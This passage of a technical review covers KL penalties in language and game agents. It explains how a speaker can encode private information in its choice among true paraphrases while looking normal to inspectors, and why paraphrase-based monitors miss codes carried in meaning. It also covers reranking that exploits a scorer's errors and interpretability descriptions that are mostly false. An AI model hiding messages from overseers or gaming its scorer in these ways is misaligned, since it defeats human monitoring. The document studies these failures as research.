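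The number of drafts worth scoring also depends on how much data the scorer was trained on. Aouad and colleagues trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers and used each to choose among as many as 8,192 drafts. A much larger reward model labeled the comparisons, and its scores were taken as true quality. The best quality reached with any number of drafts grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest scorers, ln M fit almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but under either form quality rises slowly as comparisons are added. Their theory predicts that divergence from the anchor is useful up to about ln M, and that more selection beyond that point risks exploiting the scorer's errors.

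Huang and colleagues (a different group from the developers of ARMOR) analyze the worst case. In Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, the shortfall of best-of-n compared with a good policy is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

C/n + √n · ε

where ε is the scorer's typical error on the frozen speaker's drafts, and C measures how rarely the speaker drafts what the good policy would send. More drafts reduce the C/n term but increase the error term. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, adds a penalty based on another divergence, χ², which grows faster than KL for messages that the policy makes much more probable. The number of drafts then no longer determines how strongly the agent trusts the scorer. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the alternative did not fall.

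Best-of-n looks better when success means winning a comparison with another answer. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that it is optimal in this setting if n is well chosen, although it still exploits the scorer if n is too large. They also propose a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows. Both analyses find best-of-n with a well-chosen n adequate when the reward is simply right or wrong, as in the picture game.

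These studies measure answer quality, not language drift, and their scorers stay fixed. In a game with a joint listener, the scorer's errors can also grow during training, so a number of drafts that is safe at the start may be unsafe later.

### Sentences that the speaker never drafts

Reranking cannot produce a sentence that the frozen speaker doesn't draft. If 1% of the captioner's sentences mention the one detail that distinguishes the target, 20 drafts include such a sentence 18% of the time, 100 drafts 63% and 300 drafts 95%. If only one sentence in 10,000 mentions it, 300 drafts include it 3% of the time. The quantity C, the average of π(y)/ρ(y) over messages from the good policy π, is large if the frozen speaker ρ rarely writes what π would send. Huang and colleagues prove that with an imperfect scorer, no method of selection can guarantee a shortfall below ¼ · √C · ε, however many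 drafts it uses.

Abstract Scenes suits reranking because the captioner receives the target picture and most of its drafts describe it. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose drafts may not fit the situation at all.

For every message, the speaker has to write n drafts and the scorer has to rate them. In the game of Andreas and Klein, success on development pairs was 66% with one draft, 75% with 10, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. The last two percentage points required ten times as much computation. The ceiling σ · √(2K) also rises slowly, and doubling it from its value at 20 drafts takes about 9,700 drafts.

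Andreas and Klein tried to avoid reranking by training one network to imitate the reranker's choices. The network receives both pictures and writes a single sentence. On the development pairs, people succeeded with 69% of its sentences, compared with 83% for the reranker and 66% for the plain captioner. The gain over the captioner was not significant. Andreas and Klein suggest that the network was too shallow, or that random pairs of training pictures were too easy to tell apart to teach it much about choosing details.

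## How a fluent sentence can change its meaning

A KL penalty depends on how probable a sentence is under the policy and under the pretrained model, not on what the listener does with it. A speaker can therefore write ordinary English with only a moderate KL penalty and still use it in a way that only its training partner understands.

### What the penalty charges for

Suppose the speaker and the anchor both receive a context x, and the speaker also receives a fact c, such as which of two drawers holds a key. Let π(m|x,c) be the speaker's policy, ρ(m|x) the anchor, and π̄(m|x) the speaker's overall mix of messages in that context, averaged over the possible values of c. The log-ratio in the penalty splits into the same two parts as for a text-only anchor:

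ln( π(m|x,c) / ρ(m|x) ) = ln( π(m|x,c) / π̄(m|x) ) + ln( π̄(m|x) / ρ(m|x) )

Averaged over facts and messages, the left part is the mutual information between c and m. The right part no longer contains c, so its average is the divergence of the overall mix from the anchor:

average KL(π, ρ) = I(c; m | x) + KL(π̄, ρ)

*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) proves a special case in which different facts never share a message. If the overall mix of messages matches the anchor, revealing a fact has a KL penalty of −ln of that fact's probability, or 4.6 nats for a fact that holds one time in a hundred.

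Neither term depends on what the words mean. If all the facts are equally likely, a speaker can swap the messages it uses for any two of them without changing either term. Suppose one anchor has no information about where the key is and produces four sentences equally often: "the key is in the left drawer", "the key is in the right drawer", "the key is in a drawer" and "one of the drawers has the key". A second anchor, which has that information, names the correct drawer 48% of the time and the wrong one 2% of the time, and uses each of the two vague sentences 25% of the time. The table compares three speakers, each paired with a listener that has learned its code.

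| Speaker | KL to the anchor without the fact | KL to the anchor with the fact | Success with its listener | Success with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the correct drawer | 1.39 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the wrong drawer | 1.39 | 3.91 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses one vague sentence for left, the other for right | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the anchor isn't given the fact, all three, including the honest description, receive a penalty of 0.69 nats for revealing where the key is and another 0.69 nats for using only two of the four sentences.

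### Two paraphrases as a code

The third speaker's code is the hardest to notice, because both of its sentences are true. If a simpler anchor uses only the two vague sentences, each half the time, the speaker's overall mix matches it exactly. The KL divergence is then just the information the code transmits, ln 2 or 0.69 nats. If opening the correct drawer earns a reward of 1, the code raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. This gain exceeds the KL penalty whenever 0.69β is less than 0.5, which means any β below about 0.72. In their picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues used β = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and −1. With those settings, a one-bit code like this would raise the expected reward by 1 and add a penalty of 0.07.

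When β is above 0.72, the KL penalty for a perfect code exceeds the reward it gains, but a partial code can still gain more than it is penalized. Once the listener follows the code, the formula for π\* implies that the speaker's best policy is to send the agreed sentence with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)). This is 80% at β = 0.72 and 62% at β = 2. Close to the pretrained model, the penalty grows with the square of the speaker's deviation, while the reward grows in proportion to it, so at any β a small enough deviation gains more reward than it is penalized.

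Inspecting the text would not expose the code, because the speaker sends each sentence as often as the anchor does. The pattern is visible only to someone who also knows where the key was each time. Longer texts can encode more. A message of ten sentences, each with two equally natural wordings, can distinguish 1,024 facts with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, which is within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful continuations. Sullivan and Koller make the related point that the interpretation of reasoning text can shift while its wording stays the same.

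### A speaker limited to human captions

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether meaning can drift even when the speaker writes nothing of its own. Their speaker used the product-of-experts reranker to choose among up to five captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. The listener learned alongside the speaker. The researchers varied how much of the two agents they trained through the game. In the most restricted version, the speaker's image-recognition network stayed frozen and only its reranker learned from the reward. The other versions also trained the speaker's image network, or both agents' image networks.

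| What the game could change | Success with joint listener | Success with people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

The more the agents could adapt, the better they understood each other and the worse people understood the speaker. The agents' success rose by 0.08, while people's fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The drop for people is small, about two standard errors if each figure rests on 400 judgments, as in the main comparison of speakers.

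In the round with "Mike has a hat", the caption was true of both pictures, so its content did not help to find the target, but the speaker's choice of it over the target's other captions could. If the speaker tends to choose the hat caption when the target's hat is yellow, or when the target picture is darker, a listener that learns from the correct answers can learn this rule. A choice among five captions can carry up to ln 5, or 1.61 nats, of information, more than twice what is needed to identify one of two pictures. Training the image networks probably makes such rules easier to form, because the networks can learn to detect features that no caption mentions.

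People also agree on special meanings with a partner, which psychologists call conceptual pacts. Such a pact is harmless if the person who has to understand it helped form it. In the caption experiment, however, two networks formed the pact during training, and the people who later read the captions had no way to learn it. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) deliberately trains vision-language models to form conventions over repeated reference games, with a separately fine-tuned listener that guesses the picture from the conversation so far. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that multimodal language-model agents succeed in reference games without forming any pacts.

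A KL penalty reduces this kind of drift but does not eliminate it. The speakers that Lazaridou and colleagues fine-tuned on the reward succeeded more often with the joint listener than with people, by a margin of 0.20 without the penalty and 0.10 with it. For the penalized speaker, a message's word overlap with human captions of the target significantly predicted whether a person would pick the right picture, but its probability under either a language model or a captioning model did not.

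### Better anchors, fixed listeners and human tests

An anchor that receives the same input as the speaker heavily penalizes false statements, as in the drawer example, but it penalizes a choice between true sentences much less. If people choose between two wordings regardless of where the key is, an anchor given the key's location also assigns each wording half the probability, so the KL penalty for the two-paraphrase code is still 0.69 nats.

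The anchor must also have been trained on text by people who were using the information. Training on descriptions of single pictures would not teach a captioner to avoid "Mike has a hat" when both pictures show a hat, even if developers found a way to feed it the second picture. It would learn to give that sentence a low probability if it were trained on captions that people wrote to tell two pictures apart.

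A fixed listener cannot learn a new convention, but the speaker can still exploit its mistakes, as the negotiating agents did. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained speakers with a fixed listener, the KL-penalized speaker did 6 percentage points better with that listener than with people. The gap was 10 points when the speaker trained with a joint listener. With the fixed listener, the product of experts had a gap of 7 points and the noisy channel had a gap of 1 point.

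Among speakers trained with joint listeners, success with the fixed listener significantly predicted success with people, but success with the joint listener did not. A developer without human judges could therefore treat poor success with a fixed listener as a warning sign, provided the speaker never trained against that listener.

Listener models can learn from how people process a description as well as from which object they choose. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), a listener model learns to estimate where people look as they take in a description, and the speaker is rewarded based on those estimates. The estimates show which words helped the search, and speakers trained this way refer to objects much more effectively than speakers rewarded only for the outcome. A code that works only between two networks would get little reward from an accurate model of human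 gaze, though the speaker could still exploit any errors in the model.

Tests with people measure pragmatic drift directly, but a judge who sees many messages from one speaker may learn its habits, which would hide the drift. To limit this, Lazaridou and colleagues mixed messages from several similar speakers in each session. A human test detects a private convention after it has formed. To prevent one, people would have to supply the reward during training, which takes far more judgments than a test does.

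### Language models that describe activations to each other

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two large language models as speaker and listener under a KL penalty. Anthropic researchers developed it to interpret activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. The speaker describes one activation in English, and the listener tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both begin with supervised training on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to the activation. They then train together, and the speaker's reward rises as the listener's error falls.

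The KL penalty keeps the speaker close to what it was after supervised training. Nothing else in the objective requires the descriptions to be readable or true. In early experiments without the supervised start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs begin to produce garbled text while reconstruction improved. With the supervised start, the descriptions stayed readable, although their writing quality declined steadily. In three Claude models, the share of the activations' variance that the listener could recover rose from 0.3–0.4 after supervised training to 0.6–0.8.

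To look for a private code, the researchers rewrote the descriptions before passing them to the listener. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) ran a similar test on a released pair based on Qwen2.5-7B, expecting to find a private dialect. Denamganaï measured how far a rewrite moved the rebuilt activation, as a percentage of its distance from the activation rebuilt from a different conversation's description. A paraphrase by an outside model moved it by a median of 2.1%, and shuffling the individual words moved it by 15.2%. About 5% of the paraphrases moved it by more than 25%, and reading the paraphrases did not reveal which ones.

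These tests can detect a code in the wording, such as the two-paraphrase code, because a paraphrase scrambles it. But they would miss a code in the meaning. If "punk" stands for "child", a faithful paraphrase or French translation still mentions a punk.

Editing a description gives better evidence about meaning. Given the first line of a couplet about a carrot, Claude Opus 4.6 usually rhymed it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit-related words in the speaker's description with mouse-related ones, had the listener turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model switched to the mouse rhyme in about half of the attempts. This would be unlikely if the speaker and listener used "mouse" to mean something unrelated, so at least some of the words kept their ordinary sense.

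But many of the claims are false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the Opus 4.6 speaker's claims about the text were accurate 64% of the time for general themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that the training criterion cannot correct this, because the listener only has to tell the activation apart from others, and a sentence can contain enough information for that while describing the activation wrongly.

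Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. The test gave the listener different descriptions and checked which one brought it closest to the true activation. The speaker's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat copies of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%, chance 50%). One false copy only changed "trademark" to "copyright". Such edits increased the listener's error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The test covers one pair of models and assumes that the speaker's original claims were true, but many were not.

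*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the anchor's contribution most directly. It trained two pairs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. One pair started from Claude's ordinary summaries, and the other started from statements that Claude was told to make related to the text but false. After training, Claude judged the claims in 1,000 descriptions from each pair.

| Supervised start | Variance explained before reward training | After | True claims before reward training | After |
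|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The pair that started from false statements did the task nearly as well as the other pair, even though almost everything it wrote was false. Reward training did little to make its statements true, and it made the other pair's statements less true. A KL penalty toward a pretrained speaker preserves the way that speaker describes its input, whether or not the descriptions are accurate.

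Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything false, and that word may carry most of the useful information. A pair whose starting summaries contained only the final paragraph, the part about the last word, reached 0.67. The false statements could be filler that the listener ignores, or they may vary with the text in a regular way that the listener has learned to decode. The post discusses both possibilities but doesn't establish which is correct.

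Another experiment in the post suggests that the anchor constrained the speaker only weakly. Claude's summaries all ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After supervised training, the speaker added it to every description, so the anchor gave it a probability close to one. Reward training removed it completely in fewer than 100 updates. The sentence used up part of the 150-token limit on descriptions and gave the listener no information.

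In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained pairs on Qwen3-8B for 500 updates, with β = 0.01 toward the starting speaker and three random seeds per version. In the first 100 updates, scores rose on all of their tests of how informative the descriptions were. After that, reconstruction kept improving but some scores fell, including how often a description mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem. They then tried rewarding truth directly, training for 50 more updates with an added reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which compared each description with the text and with several sampled continuations. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was in how often they reported a concept that the researchers had injected into the activation.

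When Bazzani and Mossing instead penalized false claims throughout training, the speaker made fewer of them mainly by becoming vague. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary speaker placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the speaker penalized throughout training referred to a "likely university setting".

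## Planning that stays close to human play: the Diplomacy agents

An agent's moves can drift away from human play, just as its words can drift away from human language. In a game that requires cooperation, an agent trained only to win may settle on conventions that its copies follow but people do not. To address this problem in the board game Diplomacy, researchers at Meta put the KL penalty inside the planner that chooses the agent's moves.

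### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on a map of 75 provinces. Thirty-four provinces contain a supply center, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each player starts with three or four centers and one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each center. Each turn, the players secretly write orders for all their units, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, or support another unit's hold or move, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Players may support anyone's units, and they can hardly win without help from others.

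Many games end in a draw. A player's score is then the square of their number of centers, divided by the sum of the squares for all players. Someone with 10 centers against three rivals with 8 each scores 34%. If all seven play equally well, each averages one-seventh, or 14.3%.

In the full game, players can negotiate privately, as the later agent Cicero does. The "no-press" version forbids messages, so players can communicate only through their orders. For example, a player may support a neighbor's unit to propose an alliance.

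Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, is not enough for Diplomacy. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. Cooperation removes that guarantee, because there may be arbitrarily many ways to cooperate and people use only a few of them. In their example, agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

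An earlier agent, DORA, learned Diplomacy from self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly in the full game against six human-like agents. Two agents trained separately by the same method could each play very poorly among copies of the other, as a speaker of English and a speaker of the reversed code would in the button game. Starting self-play from a network that imitates people helps, but the agent still drifts away from human play as training continues.

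### How piKL plans a turn

Athul Paul Jacob, who also led the MiniRTS experiments, developed the planner piKL with others at Meta. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, begin with a network trained to imitate human players. This network is the anchor, ρ. Each player i then has the utility

U = (expected value of the game for i) − λ · KL(π, ρ)

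where π is the player's policy for the current turn and λ is the price of each nat of divergence.

Each unit has about 26 valid orders, so a player with six units can choose among about 309 million combinations. The planner therefore draws up to 30 likely combinations for each player from the imitation network. A second network estimates how strong each player's position would be after any joint choice.

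The planner then simulates the turn 512 times. In each round, it samples a combination of orders for every player from that player's current policy. It updates Q(a), the average value that each of a player's options a would have had against the others' sampled choices so far. It then sets that player's next policy to

π(a) ∝ exp( ( Q(a) + λ · ln ρ(a) ) / (κ + λ) )

where κ is a temperature that shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. The agent finally plays from the average of its policies over all rounds.

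Once κ is negligible, the formula becomes

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

which has the same form as the best policy for a language model under a KL penalty, with the planner's estimate Q in place of the reward. With only 30 options, the planner can calculate it exactly. However, Q depends on what the other players do, and the planner applies the same rule to them. The repeated rounds serve to find policies that fit together, each one a good response to the others given the cost of leaving the anchor.

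Suppose people choose move A nine times in ten and move B once, but B is slightly better.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Value Q | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Policy at λ = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Policy at λ = 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

At λ = 0.1, the agent plays almost as people do, with a divergence of 0.01 nats. At λ = 0.01, it nearly always takes the better move, with a divergence of 1.96 nats. The agent is equally likely to choose either move at λ = 0.05/ln 9, or about 0.023. At λ = 0.1, a small difference in value therefore has little effect on the agent's play, but a blunder that loses half the value of the game would become very rare.

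Jacob and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, piKL's divergence from its anchor is at most the range of the rewards divided by λ, the same kind of limit that applies to a language model with a fixed anchor. For rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 0.001 allows a divergence of 1,000 nats, so the limit constrains the policy very little when the penalty is weak. They also prove that in two-player zero-sum games, the policies come close to an equilibrium of the original game when λ is small. This second guarantee does not apply to Diplomacy, which has seven players.

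### The penalty hidden in tree search

Chess and Go programs had been using a KL penalty without anyone having designed it as one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position, it tries the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · ρ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where n(a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves, ρ is a network's first guess at good moves, and c is a constant. The final policy plays each move in proportion to how often the search tried it.

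Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that this policy approximates the solution of

maximize Σ Q(a) · π(a) − λ · KL(ρ, π), with λ = c · √N / (k + N)

where k is the number of legal moves. If π(a) stands for the move's share of the visits, counting one extra visit for each move, the second term of the search rule is exactly λ · ρ(a)/π(a). Each visit to a move raises its share and so lowers this term. The search therefore pushes the totals for all moves toward the same number α, which gives

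π(a) = λ · ρ(a) / (α − Q(a))

This is the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derived for a forward KL penalty, so AlphaZero uses forward KL, while piKL uses reverse KL. In the two-move example, forward KL would give move A a share of 0.83 at λ = 0.1, close to piKL's 0.85. At λ = 0.01, it would give move A a share of 0.18, three times piKL's share. Jacob and colleagues chose reverse KL because it was easier to analyze and implement, and they report that the exact form was not critical for their purposes.

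Jacob and colleagues print the tree-search objective with a plus sign before the KL term. This must be a slip, since maximizing that expression would reward the policy without limit for abandoning moves that people play. Grill and colleagues use a minus sign, which is needed to derive the search rule. The main text of Jacob and colleagues also has λ growing with √N, whereas their appendix and Grill and colleagues have it shrinking roughly as 1/√N, so that the first guess matters less as the search gathers evidence. With only 49 visits and c = 2, λ is 0.29 under the appendix's formula and 14 under the main text's. The experiments used the standard search rule, so neither slip affects the results.

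### Chess and Go

In AlphaZero, ρ comes from self-play and the penalty only guides the search. Jacob and colleagues replaced ρ with a network trained on human games, so the penalty pulls the search toward human play. For chess they used Maia, a set of networks that each imitate players of a certain rating on the website Lichess. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The table gives the share of human moves that each version predicted correctly and its win rate against the same network without search. The chess figures are for players rated 1900 to 1999.

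| Constant c | Chess moves predicted | Chess win rate | Go moves predicted | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | | 57.8% | |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Over most of this range, search made the agent both stronger and more human-like. This is plausible because people plan too, and a network that only imitates their moves captures that planning imperfectly. Search improved prediction of players' moves by only 0.2 percentage points for those rated around 1100. For the 1900 group, the gain grew from about 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest ones. Strength alone does not make play human-like. KataGo, a Go program whose versions range from strong amateur to superhuman level, predicted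 only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves.

The gains in prediction are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points. Jacob and colleagues did not test the agents against people.

### Diplomacy and Hanabi

In Diplomacy, they placed one piKL agent in games with six copies of the imitation network.

| Planner | Average score against six imitation agents |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
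| λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted the orders in held-out human games as accurately as the imitation network, yet scored about one and a half times an equal share. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher than the planner without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6 points more accurately.

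Staying near human play probably improved the score because the planner also applies the penalty to the other six players. Without the penalty, the planner models them as always finding the best reply, but in these games they play like people. The result in a mixed pool fits this explanation. When the opponents included other planners as well as human-like agents, piKL at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, only slightly above the 31.3% for a planner without a penalty.

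Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a closer parallel to language. Players cannot see their own cards and can give each other only a limited number of hints, so they rely heavily on conventions about what a hint implies. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation network on about 236,000 online two-player games, then added a planner that chooses each action with probability proportional to ρ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ). The values of λ are larger here because a perfect game is worth 25 points.

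| Player | Human moves predicted | Average score with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| Planner, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Planner, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Planner, no penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |

Two planners without the penalty scored lower than two with it. Each planner models its partner as the imitation network, and the penalty keeps the partner's actual play close to that model. Much of the gain over imitation came from avoiding blunders that end the game with no points. When every agent always took its most probable action, which avoids many such blunders, the imitation network scored 19.7 and the planner at λ = 2 scored 22.9. Jacob and colleagues read through games and found that the planner kept the human signaling conventions, but these scores come from games between copies of the same agent, so they don't measure how well it plays with people.

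### Different penalties for different players

Using a single λ treats all players as equally careful. In the two-move example, λ = 0.01 gives move A a probability of 6%. If A were worse than the other move by 0.2 instead of 0.05, its probability would fall to about two in 100 million, even though nine in ten people play it.

Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a probability distribution over λ in a planner they call DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). In each round of planning, every player draws a λ at random and follows the piKL formula with that value. In most turns, λ was equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. With this mixture, the planner still assigns a probability of about 14% to the bad version of move A, nearly all of it from the most human-like type of player.

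The agent itself plays with λ = 0.0001. It therefore models the other players as more human-like, on average, than itself, which makes sense because they do not know which type of player it is. On the first turn, it uses larger values of λ, including 0.01 for its own play, so that its openings are varied and resemble human ones.

This design falls between two simpler ones. One models every player as planning as well as it does, so it will mispredict people. The other looks for the best response to the imitation network, so it will learn to exploit blunders that the network makes and people mostly avoid. Bakhtin and colleagues built an agent of the second kind, BRBot, for comparison.

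The planner also generates training data. The value network and the move-proposal network are first trained by imitation on about 46,000 online games. In self-play, DiL-piKL computes policies and values for each turn, and the two networks learn from them. Moves are chosen using a randomly drawn λ, so the networks see positions that arise from human-like play as well as from strong play. The anchor stays fixed throughout training.

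The resulting agents are Diplodocus-Low, trained with λ at 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High, trained with λ at 0.01 or 0.1. Both plan with the same settings in actual games. Training with the penalty was essential. When Bakhtin and colleagues attached DiL-piKL to networks that had only imitated people, it did little better than a planner without any penalty.

### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, so each agent played 50 games. All the players were anonymous. The people knew that one of their opponents was an agent, but not which one. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes so that they had less reason to collude. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games and uses Elo ratings, which account for the strength of the opponents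 and the country a player started with.

| Participant | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

Diplodocus-High scored about three standard errors above an equal share. Its lead over DORA was also nearly three standard errors, but its lead over BRBot and the best human players was well within the margin of error. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group, not that it beats the best of them. Two people had higher averages, 35% over two games and 29% in a single game. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended some of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules intended.

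DORA never saw human games, so it differs from Diplodocus in more than the penalty. DNVI is a better comparison because it starts from the same kind of imitation networks as Diplodocus but trains without a penalty. In games among AI agents, Diplodocus-Low scored 29%, Diplodocus-High 28%, DNVI 15% and DORA 13%, with standard errors of 1 point. However, five of the eight regular opponents also used DiL-piKL, which may have favored Diplodocus.

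The drift is more directly visible in how well the agents predict human moves. As training went on, the DORA and DNVI networks correctly predicted fewer moves in held-out human games, while Diplodocus-High stayed accurate and improved its score. Jacob and colleagues had earlier measured DORA's accuracy at 29.1%. An agent related to DNVI, whose self-play did not use the retrained move-proposing network, reached only 37.8%.

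Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed sharply on details. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another called it very weak, each after seeing seven of its games. The experts also commented on how the agents communicated through support orders. One said BRBot signaled friendship to every neighbor at once, which made the signals meaningless. Another said Diplodocus-Low proposed alliances in very human ways, with supports that made sense to a partner. DORA seemed to misjudge what people would do, and in one game kept expecting a neighbor not to attack.

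### An anchor made from an instruction

Diplomacy has a large archive of human games, but many tasks do not. For such tasks, *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) builds the anchor from a written instruction. Its method, instructRL, prompts a large language model with the instruction and a description of the current situation to rate how suitable each possible action is. These ratings form a probability distribution over actions, which serves as the anchor while the agent trains on the task reward.

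They illustrate it with a game called Say-Select. Five balls are each worth 1 or −1 point. Alice sees the values and says a number, and Bob, who can't see them, picks up a ball or quits. Once Bob picks a ball, its value becomes −1. The natural convention is that Bob picks the ball Alice names and quits when she repeats a number. Any of the 120 one-to-one matchings of numbers to balls would work equally well, but the instruction "Select the same number as Alice" singles out this one.

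In the version based on Q-learning, which estimates the value Q of each action, the agent picks the action with the highest

Q(a) + λ · ln ρ(a)

This is a likelihood bonus, not a full KL penalty, but it can still serve its purpose here, which is to break ties between conventions. A second version, for PPO, uses a penalty of λ · KL(π, ρ). The language model does not have to be good at the game. A model with about 6 billion parameters could not work out when Bob should quit, but the agent learned this from the reward.

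In Hanabi, different instructions led to agents that were equally strong but played in different styles. People coordinated significantly better with an agent when they knew its instruction. Part of the benefit therefore comes from people adapting to a convention they have been told about, whereas a private code between two networks comes with no description for them to adapt to. The method also only works for actions that can be described in words, which rules out, for example, the joint angles of a robot arm.

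### Driving with half an hour of human data

Drivers also depend on shared conventions, such as who waits at a narrow gap. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data an anchor needs to preserve these conventions. Their agent earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or leaving the road. It learns for the equivalent of about 60 years of driving in simulated traffic, where copies of the same policy control every road user.

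The anchor is a small network trained to imitate between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded human driving. The penalty is forward KL, λ · KL(ρ, π), averaged over the situations the agent encounters during self-play. Some of these situations are unlike any in the recordings, so the anchor's predictions may be poor there.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, with all other road users following their recorded paths.

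| Human data in the anchor | Collisions the agent caused | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no penalty) | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With half an hour of data, the agent caused two-thirds fewer collisions, and more data helped little beyond that. The best imitation model in the comparison, trained on 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. An earlier driving agent by Chang and colleagues also used a KL penalty, but its anchor was a large model trained on the full dataset of 500,000 scenes.

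The anchored agents left the road about twice as often as the agent without a penalty, so the overall success rate barely changed with 30 minutes of data. The penalty seems to have helped the agents deal with other road users but made them slightly worse at staying on the road, which self-play had already taught well without human data. Because the recorded road users could not react to the agent, the test shows that the agent fits in with what people did on those roads, but not how people would respond to it.

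## Cicero: supervised dialogue steered by planned moves

Cicero, an agent that Meta introduced in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate through private messages before each turn. Its developers tried to avoid language drift by training the language model only on human messages, not on the game reward. Reinforcement learning shapes the moves, and the planned moves determine what the language model writes about.

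In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues cite the earlier negotiation and MiniRTS studies as evidence of language drift in self-play. Simulating conversations during self-play would also have required an extremely large amount of compute. Cicero's planner therefore trained in games without messages.

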